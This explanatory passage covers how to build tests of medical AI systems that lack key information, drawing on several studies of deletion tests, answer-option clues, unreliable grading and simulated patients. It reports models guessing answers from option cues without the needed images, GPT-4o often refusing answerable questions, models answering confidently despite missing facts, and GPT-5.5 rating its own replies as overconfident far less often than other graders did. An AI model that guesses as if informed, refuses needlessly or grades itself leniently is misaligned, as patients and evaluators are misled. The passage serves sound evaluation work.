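Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without an image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of its success without images came from clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o got 3% right without images because it often refused to answer, so scoring accuracy alone would have ranked the most cautious model last.

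Adding an "Unknown" option didn't solve the problem. The models' accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, apparently because they treated "Unknown" as one more wrong answer to eliminate. These models are old, and newer ones may be even better at guessing from partial information.

The deletion test is less vulnerable to lucky guesses because it scores whether the model mentions the missing input. Restoring several values also helps, because a single guess can't be right for all of them if they require different advice.

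### Deletions that fail or give themselves away

Deleting text doesn't always remove the information needed to answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Its author later checked 33 of the shortened conversations and judged that 14 were still answerable. Seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, where expressing medical uncertainty would have been wrong anyway.

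The same study removed the patient descriptions from exam questions and added an option for insufficient information. On one set of questions, the models chose a medical answer anyway 10% to 20% of the time. On another set they did so 86% to 92% of the time, mainly because many of those questions could be answered without the description. Because of this flaw in the test, the second result alone is not good evidence that the models were reckless.

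Deletions can also be too obvious. Of the 33 shortened conversations, 24 stopped in the middle of a word, so a model could detect that something was missing without any medical reasoning. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models triage reports of patient safety incidents, has a less obvious clue in the length of its reports. Complete reports average about 170 words and those with missing facts about 109, so a model could do better than chance by treating short reports as incomplete. Testers can avoid both clues by rewriting each case after the deletion and replacing the lost text with irrelevant detail.

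The instructions can reveal the deletion too, so Yang and Wu didn't tell their models whether any evidence was hidden. A deletion test also needs some complete cases, to measure how often a model reports missing inputs when nothing is missing.

### Grading the replies

Testers often use a language model to grade the replies, but language models are poor at noticing what a text leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models compared an original document with an edited one. The models found most insertions, but their scores were 57% lower on average for omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a judge that assessed a clinical note as a whole approved it whether or not it included an important examination finding, but checking each fact separately revealed the omission. A grader should therefore answer a narrow question,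 such as "Does this reply explain how the advice depends on blood pressure?", instead of judging whether the reply handled uncertainty well.

The choice of grader can also change which model looks safest. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as too confident, while models from three other companies put the figure at 30%. Two independent clinicians also disagreed, rating 52% and 70% of the same replies as appropriate, so testers need more than one person to check the automated grades.

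### Realistic patients and omissions

If the model can ask questions, the test needs a simulated user to answer them. Simulated patients usually know every fact in their record and report it accurately, while real people forget the names of their medicines or answer a different question from the one the model asked. Claude Opus 5.5 answered too soon more often when Vera Zúñiga made the simulated clinician less reliable. But realistic answers make failures harder to interpret because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a model may fail because it asked the wrong question or because the simulated user gave an unhelpful reply. To separate these causes, testers could run each case twice, once with perfect answers and once with realistic ones.

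Testers should also delete the kinds of facts that people leave out. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, medical history or laboratory results, and measured how much a model's diagnostic accuracy fell. This shows which missing categories lower accuracy most, but not how often each is missing in practice. People at home nearly always describe their symptoms but often have no laboratory results.

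Deleting inputs at random simulates data that are missing completely at random, but people have reasons for what they omit. If heavy drinkers are the least likely to mention alcohol, testers who delete alcohol use at random and fill in a typical value will underestimate how often the real answer would have changed the advice.

A better test would start with real messages. Researchers could ask volunteers to write to a chatbot about a health problem of their own, then interview them and, with permission, check their records to find out what they omitted. The first message would be the incomplete case, and the interview and records would supply the true values to restore. This would cost much more than deleting sentences from exam questions, but even a few hundred such cases would show which facts people usually omit. Testers could then delete those facts from larger collections of cases at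 realistic rates.
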